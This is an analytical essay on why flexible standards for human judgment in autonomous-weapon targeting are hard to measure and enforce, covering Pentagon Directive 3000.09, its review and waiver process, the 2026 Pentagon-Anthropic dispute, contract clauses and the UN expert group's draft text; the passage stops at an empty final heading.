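# Why flexible standards for human involvement in targeting decisions are hard to measure and enforce

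## What a flexible standard is and why states use one

Governments broadly agree that people must stay involved when a weapon with some autonomy uses force, but they disagree about how to write that duty down. One option is a fixed requirement, such as having a person approve every target before the weapon fires. Many states prefer a flexible standard, a requirement whose content depends on the circumstances and is settled case by case by commanders, officials or courts. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the United Nations expert group on the subject has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026). Britain's Ministry of Defence uses "appropriate human oversight" and NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The Cove, an Australian Army professional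 journal, compared the American, British and NATO wordings in 2026 and described them as closely related.

Most policymakers and scholars accept some form of context-appropriate judgment, according to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), but it is often unclear what this means in practice. The word "appropriate" doesn't specify how much human involvement a given attack requires, so somebody still has to determine that and whether the people concerned provided it. Knowing how militaries choose and strike targets helps explain why this is difficult.

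### From finding a target to assessing the strike

Western militaries commonly divide a use of force into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), illustrates these steps with a routine mission that involves no autonomous weapons. Its author, the researcher Merel Ekelhof, drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. In the example, an F-16 pilot flies out at night, in heavy rain and under thick cloud, to attack a military compound with satellite-guided bombs.

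Most of the thinking happens before take-off. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander vet the compound, and the pilot gets a package with its description and coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage, a recommended weapon, the aim point and the weather forecast. The find step is then mostly navigation. The fix step requires positive identification, but the pilot cannot identify the target by eye in this weather and so relies on the aircraft's systems and the earlier vetting. The track step takes no effort because the target is a building. The staff have already done the work of the target step, which is to consider the law, the harm to bystanders and the danger to friendly forces. Where the risk of collateral damage is low, the pilot may have permission to strike without calling back. In the engage step, a computer suggests the best moment for release, the pilot presses the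 switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. The assess step is often limited to confirming that the bomb hit, because the crew can see so little of the ground.

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses the law. Ekelhof concludes that control over a strike is spread across many people at different stages, and that focusing on the person at the trigger leaves out most of that control. People can exercise it when they set the rules of engagement, approve the target, estimate the harm, choose the weapon, release it and, with some weapons, call it off. They have another chance during assessment, which feeds continuously back into planning under the US Air Force's *AFDP 3-60, Targeting*.

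The division of labour changes with time pressure. When a target turns up unexpectedly, the crew may get only the information they need to carry out the attack, and sometimes don't know what kind of target it is. The division is different again in ground combat. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describe a squad entering a building. A senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission, and each soldier has a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. All three are exercising judgment. Anyone measuring the human judgment in an attack has to decide first whose judgment counts, because an observer in the F-16's cockpit would report a very different amount from one in the planning cell.

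Some evidence suggests that human involvement early in the targeting process helps protect civilians. From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan changed its planning to take more account of civilians, partly by establishing what normal daily life looked like in an area before striking there. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, found that these efforts reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the missions, and argued that human control over autonomous weapons will likewise work best across the whole targeting process. The Afghan evidence comes from people who had time to watch and plan, unlike a crew under missile attack.

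### Autonomous, supervised and advisory systems

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls this the standard view and finds it in the positions of the US Department of Defense, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon that a human watches and can stop. US policy also has a category for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected.

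A weapon's category depends on how people use it as well as how it is built. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can run a whole mission by itself, and the company markets it as having an operator "on the loop", able to step in. Yet in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive said the operator must make the final decision on each engagement. The same drone could therefore be autonomous, supervised or semi-autonomous depending on the orders its users follow, and an inspector who examined only the hardware could not tell which.

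A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to attack to a human. A 2025 study by SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, whereas militaries use decision support in several phases of targeting. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill at once, but one by a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it. Decision-support systems are spreading quickly. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes armed forces bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh civilian harm. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April that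 gives AI a larger role in designating targets.

Human approval is a safeguard only if the person checks the machine's recommendation. People tend to accept such recommendations without enough checking, which is called automation bias, and haste makes checking harder. The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who receives a recommendation from an ally's software at 2:47 in the morning, with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander's signature would prove that a human approved the target, but it would be little evidence of whether the human had examined it. Horowitz and Scharre give a cruder example of a human firing a weapon without controlling it, in which a person sits in a room and presses the firing button whenever a light comes on.

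### Four variables

The required involvement depends mainly on the operating environment, the type of target, the system's capability and the risk to civilians. For example, the crew of a warship on the open sea set the rules for when its missile defence may fire, switch it on, watch it, and switch it off if the situation changes, but they do not trigger each shot themselves. By Horowitz and Scharre's count, at least 30 countries have operator-supervised defences for ships, vehicles or bases, because an incoming missile may leave too little time for a person to respond. Such systems have been in service for decades without much controversy.

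If the ship sails into a strait beneath an airline route, the environment has changed, and the operator's supervision matters far more because the radar now picks up aircraft that no one may shoot at. The type of target matters too. If the ship stays on the open sea but its crew allow the system to fire at crewed aircraft as well as missiles, someone ought to identify each aircraft before the system fires, because an aircraft, unlike a missile, may have civilians aboard. Capability also matters. If the makers tested the system against one family of missiles, the crew should supervise it more closely against another. Civilian risk can rise even when the target is plainly lawful. If an interceptor misses over a harbour rather than the ocean, its fragments fall on people instead of into the water, so a commander might have to limit the directions of fire before switching the system on.

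A drone hunting fighters over a town differs from the ship in all these respects. The streets are full, the target is a person who may be a civilian or trying to surrender, software that recognises missiles well is of little use, and a mistake kills residents. Most people would want a human to look at each target, compare it with other intelligence, estimate the harm and remain able to call off the attack.

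These two cases are easy because the variables in each support the same conclusion, but variables often conflict. When a missile is heading for a ship in that crowded strait, having only seconds to respond is a reason for less human involvement, and the presence of airliners is a reason for more. None of the official wordings explains how to weigh one against the other. The list of variables is also open-ended. Just Security adds the time available and the ways a system might fail, and the British government told other states in 2019 that the capabilities and limitations of the people using the weapon matter too.

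### Rules and standards

This choice fits the distinction lawyers draw between rules and standards. A rule fixes its content in advance, as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour does. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves the content to whoever applies it. Rules are hard to write because the drafters must foresee the cases, and they work badly in cases nobody foresaw. Once written, they are easy to follow and enforce, since drivers know what to do and a police officer with a radar gun can prove a breach. Standards are quick to draft and fit unusual cases better. But everyone who applies one must work out what it means in each case, the people bound by it cannot be sure beforehand what they must do, and two honest judges may disagree afterwards.

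In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons, proposed that every attack require, at minimum, a commander with full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to suspend the attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre answered that soldiers have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since the catapult, and that nobody can recall a thrown rock. Taken literally, these requirements would outlaw much of what armies have always used, including weapons that raise no new problem, so a single demanding rule for all weapons fails. The objection has less force against a narrower rule, such as one that covers only attacks on people in populated areas.

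The drawback of a flexible standard appears later, when someone has to defend or judge a decision. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), by the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen, quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who suggests that the laws of war may be deliberately vague to leave room for expert judgment, much as judges have discretion in sentencing. The vagueness also lets a commander defend a decision by appealing to experience. That defense may be fair to a commander who judged well under pressure, but one who judged badly can use it too.

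### Crootof's case for imprecision, and its floor

Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, gave the best-known defence of vague wording in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control" to "appropriate judgment", but it is no more exact. One state could read it as requiring informed approval of each action a weapon takes. Another might require only an operator with a veto, and a third might count writing the original program as sufficient control.

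Crootof thinks this looseness is useful. International law depends on states' consent, and states will often accept a broad principle before they agree on its content. They accepted a right to life, for example, while disagreeing over abortion and capital punishment. A broad term can also rule out the extremes immediately and adapt as technology changes. Existing weapons law works this way. It forbids weapons that are by nature indiscriminate, and states have disagreed in good faith about which weapons that covers. Campaigners argued that it already outlawed anti-personnel landmines. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not unlawful in themselves.

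The landmine dispute can also be read as evidence against Crootof's argument. Both sides accepted the standard, but that did not settle whether a particular mine was legal. Crootof concedes that listing the elements of control does not remove the difficulty either. States will argue about "informed decisions", "sufficient information" and "proper training" instead of "meaningful".

Crootof therefore argues that no interpretation of human control may weaken three existing duties: to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. If a precision-guided weapon would endanger fewer people than a piloted bomber, a state should not have to choose the bomber just because a human is flying it.

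Crootof's floor protects people from the effects of an attack, and would stop a state from demanding so much human control that more of them die. It does not set a minimum amount of human involvement. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* looks for such a minimum, a threshold of human agency that every attack must meet. Using existing law as the floor is also difficult because much of that law consists of standards too. What counts as "excessive" harm or "feasible" precautions is decided case by case.

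### Why lawful effects might matter more than human control

Supporters of flexibility can also question whether human control matters in itself. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, argued in 2019 that operating a weapon by hand has no intrinsic value. On this view, human control is worth having when it serves the treaties' aim of protecting civilians. Jensen makes a similar legal argument from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The article sets out precautions that those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must take. Jensen reads it as prescribing an analysis, which a machine may one day complete as well as a person or better. The Red Cross reads the same law as calling for people to make context-specific judgments. States have not reached a consensus on either reading.

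Another argument is that people can stay in charge of a weapon without watching it. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that limits set beforehand on a weapon's targets and operations can keep responsibility clear even if nobody supervises it live. *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015) finds that autonomous weapons could be lawful in many situations if states follow steps like those in NATO doctrine and humans decide when and how to use the weapons. Hepworth and colleagues would replace the word "control" with "command", because a commander who states an intent and trusts subordinates to carry it out does not direct their every movement.

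I find the case against a uniform rule strong. Requiring a person to approve each target would make some missile defences useless and would not help the civilians the rule is meant to protect.

The claim about effects is harder to use in practice, because effects can be as difficult to observe as judgment. If lawful results are what matter, someone has to find out what the results were, and the F-16 crew in the rain could report little more than a hit.

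The argument about advance limits can also be taken too far. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) contends that humans always control autonomous weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. If that were enough to meet the standard, every weapon would pass. But Deveraux also calls for trained and certified staff, restrictions suited to each mission, and set procedures for reporting and investigating when an attack goes wrong.

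### Three questions to ask of any standard

Whether a flexible standard constrains anyone depends on three easily confused things. One is whether someone with authority defined the required level of involvement before the attack. The Cove's commander had no such definition. Under time pressure, the commander asked the legal officer whether the ally's standard or Australia's applied, then improvised a procedure.

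Another is whether anyone recorded what the humans did. An engagement record holds the stored data, the system's output and the human actions behind a single use of force. The decision is auditable if an outsider can later use this record to judge whether the people involved met the standard. If the record contains only the approval, the outsider cannot tell whether the commander considered the decision carefully or approved it just because the system prompted them to.

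The last is whether anyone could act on a breach. CNN reported in 2026 that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but puts no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. Even a good record of what happened may not make anyone criminally liable. Crootof describes an operator who makes an informed decision to use a well-tested autonomous weapon, which then does something unforeseen and gravely unlawful. Investigators could name the person in charge, but international criminal law generally requires wilful conduct, and nobody acted wilfully. To address this accountability gap, Crootof proposes a separate system of "war torts", under which states would owe compensation for serious violations without anyone having to prove a crime.

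## The Pentagon's rule on human judgment

The American wording comes from Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and one of his successors, Kathleen Hicks, reissued it in January 2023 as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons with autonomous functions from design and testing to use in combat.

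The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, though people often think it does. American policy prohibits neither developing nor using such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on human control, was by 2023 running the Pentagon office that receives requests for review. When the new version of the directive came out, he told reporters that it prohibits no particular weapon and is "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported.

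### The duty and what it leaves open

The armed services must design these weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The controls must show a trained operator which actions the system will perform, which are left to the operator, and how to switch the system's functions on and off. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The services must also write doctrine, train operators and certify that the training prepares them to exercise appropriate levels of judgment.

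People who authorise or operate the weapons have a separate duty to act with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Commanders in the field must use each weapon in keeping with its design, testing and approval.

Neither version defines "appropriate levels". The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, noticed in 2023 that the department had rewritten the document and again left the phrase unexplained. The omission was deliberate. In August 2018 American diplomats gave the UN expert group a working paper, the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), which called "appropriate" a flexible term and rejected any "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". The right level, they wrote, can differ with:

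- the weapon system
- the domain of warfare, such as land, sea or air
- the type of warfare
- the operational context
- the function within a single weapon

The last item is the least obvious. For example, a system might properly track a missile with no human help while a person decides whether the system should be on. The list only partly matches the four variables. It omits civilian risk, although the paper elsewhere tells states to follow the law-of-war principles that protect civilians. It also omits target type, unless "operational context" covers it.

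The paper's best argument is that judgment is different from control. Like Horowitz and Scharre's button-presser, an operator who approves every recommended strike by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment", even with control over every part of the weapon. Automation can also improve judgment by taking over routine tasks and leaving the operator time to understand the situation. The Americans cite an Air Force system that briefly takes control from the pilot when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, does what the pilot would have wanted, and returns control once the danger has passed.

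They also argued that states should not try to write international standards for human involvement, because technology would soon make them obsolete. That is a fair objection to technical specifications, but it is weaker against a requirement that the government state what level of judgment it considers appropriate for each weapon, since officials could revise the statement whenever the weapon changed. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that the United States again declined to accept fixed thresholds at the UN talks that ended in March 2026.

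### Senior review

The directive's main check is senior review, in which top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons twice. The first approval comes before formal development, roughly when a preliminary design is complete. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. The second approval comes before fielding, or putting the weapon into operational use. At that stage, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Each group has its own list of things to verify.

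| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise appropriate levels | Equipment, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed them to do so |
| Limits on an engagement | The weapon will stay within the intended time and area, or else stop or get operator input | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use take account of it | No separate item |
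| Failure and interference | The design minimises both | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training and controls they can readily understand |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles for AI | Use will follow those principles |
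| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

These are serious checks, and the second list requires evidence for matters on which the first requires only plans. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers, but accepts that it shows the department is serious about having policies and processes in place.

If engineers substantially change an approved weapon's algorithms, or the services want to use it in a new environment, against new targets or for a new kind of mission, the weapon must go through both stages again when the change goes beyond what the officials approved. The officials are therefore deciding about one weapon in a stated range of circumstances, including several on which "appropriate" depends. A review done well turns the loose standard into something close to a rule for that weapon.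 But outsiders can't see the rule, and the directive doesn't require the officials to record what level of judgment they found appropriate or why.

### Exemptions and waivers

Many weapons never need senior review. The largest exempt group is semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators select each target or "specific target group". The Department of Defense defines that phrase to include a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. A drone is semi-autonomous if its operator sends it against a column of tanks on the screen. The same drone, unmodified, is autonomous if the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley.

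Homing munitions that find their target after launch make the distinction even less clear. They count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the targets the operator chose. So a weapon's category, and therefore whether it needs review, can depend on a prediction about what will be in front of the seeker when it switches on.

Operator-supervised systems are exempt when they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The targets must be materiel, meaning equipment. The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), instead barred these defences from selecting humans as targets. Neither wording expressly covers crewed aircraft, which are equipment with people inside.

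A similar exemption covers supervised systems that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, but it doesn't require the attack to be too fast or too large for people to handle. The usual reason for reducing human involvement in missile defence is that the crew will die if they wait. That reason doesn't apply to uncrewed craft, so it is odd that their exemption has the looser conditions. The last exemption, for systems that use jamming or other non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, raises fewer difficulties.

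The organisation that wants to build a weapon usually decides whether it is exempt. A working group can advise, but only when a service asks, and all its members are government employees or serving military personnel. Pentagon acquisition guidance must require the service to document its reasons for claiming an exemption, before development and again before fielding. This creates a useful record, but the directive does not require a senior official to approve the claim. Field commanders may not later use an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption without going through review, but the directive contains no procedure for detecting violations.

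Even a weapon that needs senior review can avoid it. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials who take part in reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review once the emergency is over. A waiver removes only the senior approvals. The military service must still design the weapon to allow appropriate judgment, test it and have lawyers examine it. Some waiver power is hard to avoid, because a war can start before a review is finished, but an expiry date would have kept waivers from lasting indefinitely.

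### Where the gap arises

An autonomous drone could pass both reviews, have a clear screen, a working stop button and a trained operator, and still hit a bus during an attack while the operator is looking at a phone. The drone would have complied with the directive because its design allowed human judgment, even though the operator exercised none.

The directive's duty of "appropriate care" applies to this operator. But to prove a breach, an investigator would have to establish how much attention this attack required and what the operator was looking at. Nobody is required to have written down how much attention the attack needed, and the directive doesn't require anyone to keep data that would show what the operator was looking at. The Pentagon's testing office sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service, and the weapon's technology and data sources must be auditable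 by "relevant personnel". Those provisions could support a good record of an engagement, but they mainly concern how the machine performs, and the relevant personnel are the department's own.

The United States responded to the worry about accountability in its 2018 paper. It argued that machines are not moral agents, so people remain responsible for their decisions to use force whatever weapon they choose, and the lack of manual control creates no accountability gap. This is persuasive as a statement of who is responsible, but it doesn't help anyone prove that a responsible person fell short. The commander of the drone unit is answerable for what happened to the bus, but if that commander says the level of supervision was appropriate to the circumstances, there is no published figure or description to check the claim against.

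The directive also names no penalty for violating it. Senior reviewers can block a weapon before it is fielded, which is a strong sanction, but after that, enforcement depends on ordinary military discipline and the law of war.

### How many reviews and waivers

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the rule, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". That could mean that the department was building nothing that needed a review, or that the exemptions covered everything it built.

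The department then stopped answering the question. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) records the trade outlet's several attempts to learn whether any weapon had gone through the revised process. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular systems and gave no explicit reason. In August 2023, one said that the process had started but that the details were classified. The public record shows zero reviews up to March 2019, and no count of later reviews, refusals or waivers appears to be public.

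Congress has given itself a better view:

- A law for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain it.
- A law for fiscal year 2025 requires a yearly report through 2029. As the Emerging Technology Observatory, which catalogues AI legislation, summarises it, the report must list the systems that the department has approved, exempted by waiver, refused or still has under review, with dates. The first was due by the end of 2025.
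- A law for fiscal year 2026 requires notice of each waiver within 30 days after the department issues it. According to the text held by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the notice must give the rationale, the weapon and the expected duration.

These laws partly fix the waiver problem, because an official who must report a waiver's duration to Congress has to choose one. But the notice comes after the waiver, so a weapon could be in combat before any legislator hears of it, and the department may put sensitive parts in a classified annex. The committees also can't learn from a list of names and dates how much human judgment the reviewers required, such as whether a weapon's operators must look at each target.

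### The June 2026 order

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence uses of AI. It gave the secretary of war, the administration's title for the secretary of defense, 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review of the directive every year after that. The Pentagon appears not to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version still seems to be in force.

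The order says little about what should change. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. A Pentagon official could therefore cite it to justify either shortening senior review or keeping it. The order's stated policies do not include human judgment over the use of force, and it mentions "appropriate human oversight" only once, to criticize America's competitors for neglecting it. The paragraph on accountability makes commanders at every level answerable for meeting certain obligations, but these concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The order also requires a classified annex, so some of the guidance on sensitive uses may stay secret. It creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

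In a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect troops, allies and partners if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Officials could use the annual review to correct a definition that no longer fits the technology, which is the usual argument for flexible standards, but they could also use it to lower the requirements a little every year. Under the 2024 notification law, the defense committees should at least hear about each change and the reasons for it.

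### An update or an overhaul

The order reopened an argument about the directive's definitions. In July 2026, when people still disagreed about what "autonomous weapon" meant, Just Security argued that the definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. The strength of this position is that the definitions depend on what the operator does and not, as the Congressional Research Service also notes, on how sophisticated the machine is, so a new kind of AI doesn't make them obsolete.

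The border between the categories has become outdated. An update could explain when a drone such as the Altius, which can fly under several different sets of orders, must go through review, and whether an operator who accepts the software's suggestion has "selected" a target. The directive already counts weapons that cue and prioritise targets as semi-autonomous, provided the operator keeps control over which to engage. If that control amounts to pressing a button by reflex, the American paper of 2018 itself gives reason to doubt that the operator has judged anything.

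*Defining Autonomy*, a paper by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes further. It argues that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, although the decision about what to strike is moving into the software that directs many drones at once. It proposes applying the existing definition to any agent, whether it sits in a munition or in the software that commands one. The present directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it largely doesn't cover decision-support software of the kind American forces used in the 2026 Iran war.

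The proposal keeps the test of what the human does, so it is less radical than it looks. An update to the directive could achieve much the same by stating that software which commands weapons is part of the weapon. But the proposal covers too much. The researchers add that the directive would then apply to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill", which is much wider than their own definition. A program that ranks intelligence reports can lead to a kill when a person acts on its ranking, but it doesn't engage targets. If three of the department's most senior officials had to approve every such program, and approve it again after each substantial change to its algorithms, they would either become a bottleneck or start signing without reading.

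The smaller change seems better for senior review, provided it covers software that actually issues the order to strike. Advisory software needs different scrutiny. Neither proposal changes the word "appropriate", so better definitions would settle which weapons officials must examine but not how much human judgment they should require.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon buys much of its AI from private companies, so contracts offer a second way to enforce a limit. A company with a written promise can object when the department breaks it, and unlike a junior officer, the company doesn't work for the department.

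By late 2025 the department and AI developers already disagreed about who decides how the military may use a company's systems, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). One of those developers, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, then entered an open dispute with the Pentagon over terms they had already agreed. Early in 2026 the department adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then sought to remove contract safeguards against using Anthropic's models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, but Anthropic refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

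The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported statements that the Pentagon and Anthropic made on February 26. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes". He called this a common-sense request that would keep the company from jeopardising military operations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company was ready to keep working with the Pentagon but would not change its stance. He said current AI is too unreliable to power robotic weapons without endangering troops and civilians.

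Taken literally, the two men disagreed mainly about whether the limit should be binding, since one didn't intend to deploy the weapons and the other didn't want the company's models in them. A spokesman's statement of present intentions isn't binding, and intentions can change quickly. By the end of April, according to CSIS, the Pentagon was seeking roughly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and Hegseth had told Congress to expect a new command for autonomous warfare. All of that money could go to systems in which a human chooses every target, but nothing Parnell wrote would require that.

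Amodei's argument was about capability, one of the four variables, but it led to a fixed rule. That is defensible when a supplier thinks its product is nowhere near good enough, just as a manufacturer might forbid using its car tyres on aircraft. The Pentagon also had a reasonable point, because military planners can't easily rely on a tool whose maker may object in the middle of a campaign, and voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. This second objection is about who should write the limit, and Congress could meet it by writing one.

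The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a severe step against an American firm, and the dispute went to the courts. The Arms Control Association calls the Pentagon's actions in February and March unprecedented. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* set out the issues for legislators. One option, MeriTalk reported, was for Congress to wait for federal judges to rule.

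The June order then weakened every supplier's position. Agencies must ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces depend. They must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the order's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But the text leaves such companies a little room, because a company could give up any technical means of switching off its model and still hold a written promise that the department won't use it in certain weapons. It is unclear whether officials would treat the promise itself as a means of blocking use.

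### Clauses that refer back to department policy

OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February and published some of the terms. They allow all lawful uses and bar the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. They also cite the testing requirements of Directive 3000.09, giving the date of the 2023 version.

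The bar on directing weapons resembles the safeguard that Anthropic defended, but it applies only where some other text requires human control, and the directive contains no such general requirement. The directive requires designs that allow appropriate human judgment, and the United States insisted in 2018 that judgment and control differ. If the department puts a model in charge of a group of drones that choose their own targets, and the drones pass both senior reviews, department policy permits the weapon and the bar does not apply. The same is probably true if a deputy secretary waives the reviews. Under current policy, the clause therefore adds almost nothing to the department's existing obligations.

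MeriTalk lists a Senate bill, introduced in 2026, that would forbid lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorisation. If Congress passed it, a strike without that authorisation would breach the contract as well as the law.

The reference to testing is a stronger term because it is tied to the January 2023 text of the directive. That arguably keeps the testing standard in force between the parties even if a later version drops it. A clause requiring compliance with department policy "as amended" would impose the same duty at signing, but it would let the Pentagon relax that duty later by rewriting its own directive, which the president has now told it to review every year.

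Enforcing even that duty would be hard. The company must first learn of a breach, and the evidence about a strike will often be classified. The company can then complain, sue or decline to renew, but under the June order it should have no means of stopping the system. It also risks losing a large customer if it objects. The people most affected by a bad strike are not parties to the contract and can claim nothing under it.

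To add a real duty, a clause would have to set its own requirements. It might list the kinds of engagement in which a person must examine each target, or require the department to record that examination and show the record to an inspector with the right clearance. Anthropic's safeguard did set its own requirement, because it excluded "fully autonomous" weapons whatever department policy allowed, although the parties could still have argued over whether a particular drone fit that description.

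## The United Nations draft on human judgement and control

The United States can rewrite Directive 3000.09 at any time, but a text agreed between many governments would be harder to relax. Campaigners have spent more than a decade seeking one through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, CCW members held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014 and created a standing group in 2016, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). The group decides by consensus, so one government can block a sentence that all the others want.

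### Where the phrase came from

In 2024 the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on. Its central phrase became "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the word American diplomats defended in their 2018 paper, with "control", the word campaigners prefer.

Pakistan explained the difference between judgement and control in September 2025, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21. Judgement means answering the legal questions about an attack, such as whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control means being able to act on the answers by starting the attack, stopping it, or changing its target or method. A commander has judgement without control if they rightly conclude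 that a strike will kill too many people but cannot recall the drone.

"Context-appropriate" was harder to explain. At a consultation in June 2025, in den Bosch asked delegates whether someone must always directly control or oversee a weapon while it selects and engages a target. He also asked whether the phrase allowed for people sometimes doing their part before the weapon selects its target, and which circumstances should determine how much involvement is necessary and when. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists these questions in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. They are the right questions, but the drafters wrote a list of measures rather than a list of circumstances with an answer for each.

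### The measures under the phrase

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, shows the measures before the final round of bargaining. People need context-appropriate judgement and control, under this draft, so that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. States "should" ensure it through measures that include:

- keeping the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
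- making sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it can carry out autonomously
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission
- making sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
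- confining it to a defined perimeter and to military objects

The limits on targets, time and area are the most useful of these for an outside investigator, because an officer has to enter them before launch and the investigator can later compare them with what the weapon did. But the draft contains no figures, so a commander who lets a drone search for targets across a whole province for a month has still limited its area and duration. An investigator could establish that limits existed and that the drone kept to them, but not that they were tight enough.

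The state concerned also decides the consequences of a breach. The December draft required governments to have effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents and acting on them. Some delegations thought even that was too much, and in den Bosch told them in September 2026 that he had reduced the provision to its essentials, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

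### What fell out before September 2026

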